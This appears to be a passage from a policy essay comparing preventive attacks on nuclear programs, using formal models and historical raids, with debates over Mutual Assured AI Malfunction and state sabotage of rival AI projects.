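|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 70% |
| 20% | 29% | 50% |
| 30% | 32% | 25% |
| Above 35% | 0% | 0% |

Once the chance of detection passes 35 percent, arming is no longer worth the risk, so the rival has no reason to attack without evidence. Below that level, three-quarters of the attacks without evidence hit a state that wasn't arming, because the rival is willing to attack on a 25 percent suspicion. If attacking did the rival less harm, it would attack on a weaker suspicion. Debs and Monteiro reach the same result in their full model: the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit an innocent state. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

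In this model, secrecy helps a state that is arming and endangers one that is not. Hardening makes the rival demand better evidence before attacking. If an attack works only half the time, the rival in the example needs to be 50 percent sure that the state is arming, instead of 25 percent. This protects innocent states but also makes arming more attractive. Dispersal makes it harder to detect arming and harder for an innocent state to prove that it has no other sites.

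Openness protects a program less reliably in practice than in the model. Many of the nuclear programs in Fuhrmann's list of attacks and attack plans were officially peaceful and under international inspection, as Iraq's Osiraq reactor was. Inspectors can report what a plant is doing today, but an attacker may worry about what the owner will do after expelling them.

### How suspicion grows without new evidence

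Bas and Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* models an attacker deciding when to strike a nuclear program. The program passes through an early stage and an advanced one. Each period it has a chance ε of reaching the advanced stage and, once there, a chance λ of producing a weapon. The attacker occasionally learns which stage the program has reached. It attacks if the program is in the advanced stage and relaxes if the program is still in the early one.

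Most of the time it learns nothing, and its suspicion grows anyway. After i periods without news, its estimate that the program is in the advanced stage is:

estimate = R ÷ (1 + R), where R = ε × (r + r² + … + rⁱ) and r = (1 − λ) ÷ (1 − ε)

The table applies this formula to two invented programs. The first has a 10 percent chance each year of reaching the advanced stage and a 20 percent chance of finishing once there. The second has those two figures reversed.

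| Years without news | Slow start, quick finish | Quick start, slow finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 18% |
| 3 | 19% | 43% |
| 5 | 26% | 59% |
| 10 | 36% | 80% |
| Eventual limit | 44% | 100% |

The estimate for the first program levels off because Bas and Coe assume that everyone would notice a finished weapon. If the last stage is quick and no weapon has appeared after many years, the program has probably not reached that stage. An attacker that strikes when the estimate reaches 40 percent would wait sixteen years before attacking the first program and three before attacking the second. At three years, there would be a 57 percent chance that the second program was still in its early stage, in which case the attack would be what Bas and Coe call a mistaken war.

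The attacker sets its threshold so that it strikes sooner if the weapon would shift power further or if attacking would do it little harm. When the final stage becomes much easier, and so faster, the attacker usually strikes so much earlier that the program is less likely to succeed than before.

Better intelligence makes mistaken wars less likely, because the attacker sometimes learns that the program is still in its early stage and resets its estimate of how far the program has advanced. But that reassurance may also give the program time to succeed, so Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* concludes that better monitoring can sometimes help a state get the bomb.

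The historical evidence gives the theory some support. According to the same summary, preventive attacks occurred in about 6 percent of cases where intelligence put success less than four years away, compared with 1.9 percent of the others. Potential attackers were also more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider a strike in the first group. But the data cover only 219 cases, so even a 6 percent rate across all of them would mean just 13 attacks.

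Two of the best-known raids also fit the theory poorly. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, although Bas and Coe assume that nobody thought either country was close to a weapon, because neither had finished a suitable reactor. Their model keeps the value of an attack constant over time, but a reactor becomes much harder to bomb once it contains fuel, because an attack could then spread radioactive material. Barak's argument that the opportunity to attack can close explains these raids better than a rule of waiting until the program is close to success.

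In Bas and Coe's model, secrecy is less attractive for an early-stage program than it first appears, because it hides reassuring news from a rival as well as alarming news. Hardening gives the program more time by making an attack harder to carry out, provided that it is in place before the rival loses patience. Dispersal does the same if the extra sites duplicate existing ones. If a state instead uses them to try several methods at once, the rival may conclude that one will succeed soon.

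In later work, Bas and Coe find that the two sides are most likely to reach a deal when a program is rudimentary or seems close to success. The late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one may turn down an early offer and keep building. That gives it another reason to want protection during the years in between.

### The case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, apply the idea of preventive attack to AI. They expect that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and that a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody. Rivals would have a reason to stop the project in either case. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. If this made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take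 a year.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that sabotaging an AI project is much easier than protecting it. A rival could start by spying, then secretly tamper with training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on the data center's power or cooling, and use missiles only later, if at all. Burying the data center would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The owner would then struggle to add more chips, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction. A state that expects to lose its project before finishing it has little reason to bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

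Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to maintain itself, so they want states to reach understandings against fortifying large data centers. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting missile defenses because each feared that a protected rival might feel free to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to open these sites to inspection, so that rivals can leave ordinary AI services alone. AI inspectors might one day examine a project's code on site and report only whether it complied with the rules, without revealing secrets. Under this plan, states would also build large data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, to keep civilians out of danger.

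Remote siting would save lives if an attack came, but it would also make attacking more acceptable. In both formal models above, an attacker with less to lose from striking tends to strike sooner or on weaker evidence. Pledges not to fortify seem more likely to calm a rival, because they remove the incentive to strike before a site becomes safe. They work only if the rival is confident that no second, hidden site exists.

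### Objections to MAIM

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) argues that states can't watch each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. Chips and data centers are visible, but much progress comes from better algorithms, which are harder to see. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said it had surprised them. A country that stockpiles chips for a national cloud service might also look as if it were racing for superintelligence. Arnold expects monitoring to be harder still when work is spread across many laboratories and sites. He also points out that spying to monitor a project is hard to tell apart from spying to copy it.

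A false alarm could start a conflict over nothing, while a missed breakthrough could leave a state at its rival's mercy. Each side may therefore want to attack first, partly because it expects the other to reason the same way. Arnold also thinks the stakes would give both sides strong incentives to be extremely secretive and to spread disinformation that understates their progress, which would make monitoring even less reliable.

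Other critics dispute that states would know where the limits were. "Superintelligence" has no agreed test, and David Abecassis argues that a recursion might be over in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat would deter at all, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether one state could gain a decisive lead, because China is probably only months behind the United States.

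### Does the reply answer them?

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that states would spy on and threaten each other anyway, but this doesn't address Arnold's point about incentives. An explicit policy of sabotaging visible projects makes visibility riskier, and if a state hides its project in response, every estimate gets worse.

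They are more persuasive on red lines. They argue that the United States has deterred crippling cyberattacks on its power grid without saying exactly which attack would bring a nuclear response. They also consider the start of a recursion a clear enough line. That line is useful only if outsiders can tell when it has been crossed, and satellite images of a data center would not show this. AI may also take over research gradually, with people still approving a few decisions at the end.

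The dispute over how quickly a recursion would produce superintelligence may matter more. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. If a rival had a 20 percent chance each month of discovering a recursion, its chance would be 11 percent over two weeks, 49 percent over three months and more than 99 percent over two years. MAIM therefore looks feasible if a recursion takes two years, but close to useless if it takes two weeks.

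One defense of deterrence is that a threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. It can steer the state away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on protection. On this view, a state that hardens its project despite repeated warnings would also reveal its hostile intentions, which would justify stronger measures.

That last argument is the weakest part of the reply. Hardening reveals hostile intentions only if states with innocent projects rarely do it. The United Arab Emirates began considering mountain data centers after Iranian drones hit commercial ones, and there was no sign that it sought world dominance. As states take threats of sabotage more seriously, more of them will protect ordinary projects, and protection will become weaker evidence of hostile intentions. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself urges AI companies to improve their security so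 that terrorists can't steal dangerous models, and many of the same measures would keep out a rival government's spies and saboteurs.

The reply therefore makes a reasonable case for talks, inspections and agreed limits, which few of these critics oppose. It argues less convincingly that threats of sabotage will lead states to accept these measures. Like Iran, the owner of a threatened AI project may worry about who will see the inspectors' notes.

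### What leaders believe about AI

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have asked more generally whether the AI race could cause a preventive war. Most of this work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does a wide range of tasks at least as well as people. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider attacks to secure the benefits of AGI as well as attacks to deny them to a rival. They judge the danger greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military power.

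Advisers who tell governments how powerful AI may become could help them prepare, but could also give them a reason to attack, as Clark (2025) observes in *Import AI 430*. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about the size and timing of the danger might strengthen the pressure to act, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks.

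Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, discusses how to prevent such attacks in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. A state can make an attack less likely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or offer its rival something better than fighting. Hiding, hardening and dispersing belong to the first approach. Their costs come up front, and a rival can always look for something the owner left unprotected.

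Mueller adds that poor odds deter an attacker only if trying is expensive. A state may hesitate to send bombers against a target it has a 5 percent chance of destroying, but it can keep trying to break into a computer network at those odds for years. Protection against hackers may therefore reduce the damage without reducing the number of attempts. Mueller also warns against assuming that China wants to attack. It might prefer to let American companies do the expensive work and then copy it, which would make spying more useful to it than sabotage.

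Some of this research leads to advice nearly opposite to MAIM's. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to deter conflict by making its AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Spare capacity seems less likely than a secret mountain complex to alarm a rival, because it can be built in the open and spread through the commercial economy. But if a rival believes the first state to reach superintelligence will dominate the world, it would see any project it can't stop as a threat, however openly that project was protected.

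### Where the nuclear comparison holds and fails

The nuclear record is a good guide to some parts of this problem, because attackers of AI projects would also have to act on incomplete evidence, worry about hidden sites and decide whether waiting would make the target harder to destroy. The two cases differ mainly in what an attacker can know and what it has to fear.

A nuclear weapon needs a certain amount of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so a bomb program has a physical threshold. Even so, governments have argued for decades about how close Iran was to reaching it. AI has no equivalent quantity, only proposed limits on training runs, which would have to keep falling.

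An AI project could also succeed without anyone outside noticing. Rivals would then lose the reassurance that, in Bas and Coe's model, comes from seeing no finished weapon. After ten years without news of the model's slow-starting program, the chance that it has passed its early stage is 36 percent if a finished weapon would be obvious. If success could be silent, that chance is 65 percent, which includes a 46 percent chance that the program has already finished and an attack would come too late. A rival that fears this has more reason to attack early, on weaker evidence.

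Leads may also grow at different speeds. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945, but it had few and could not use them to dictate terms to the Soviet Union. An AI lead could grow much faster if AI systems speed up their own development, or disappear within months if rivals copy the methods. Rival leaders who expect the lead to grow that fast have a far stronger motive for a preventive strike than those who expect it to disappear.

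Civilian and military uses overlap in both fields, but much more in AI. Enrichment plants have few customers, so an attack on one does limited damage to the rest of the economy. Data centers that train advanced models may also serve banks, hospitals and foreign companies, which raises the political cost of bombing them. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that this overlap also makes traditional arms control unattainable, because inspectors could not check for military work without seeing many commercial and military secrets.

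The largest difference is the target's ability to retaliate. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States bombed their nuclear sites. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both have them. James Fearon, in the same collection, expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI, since a state with well-protected nuclear forces could still respond to any serious enough threat by raising the risk of nuclear war. Leaders who agree have less reason to fear losing the AI race, and bombing a rival's data centers would look much more dangerous to them. A Gulf state that hosts a large AI project but has no nuclear weapons of its own is closer to the position of Iraq or Syria.

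Nuclear weapons are poor protection against hidden sabotage, however. A government is unlikely to risk nuclear war over a failed training run, especially if it can't tell whether an enemy or an ordinary software fault caused it. Between the major powers, this makes covert attacks on networks and staff more likely than missile strikes.
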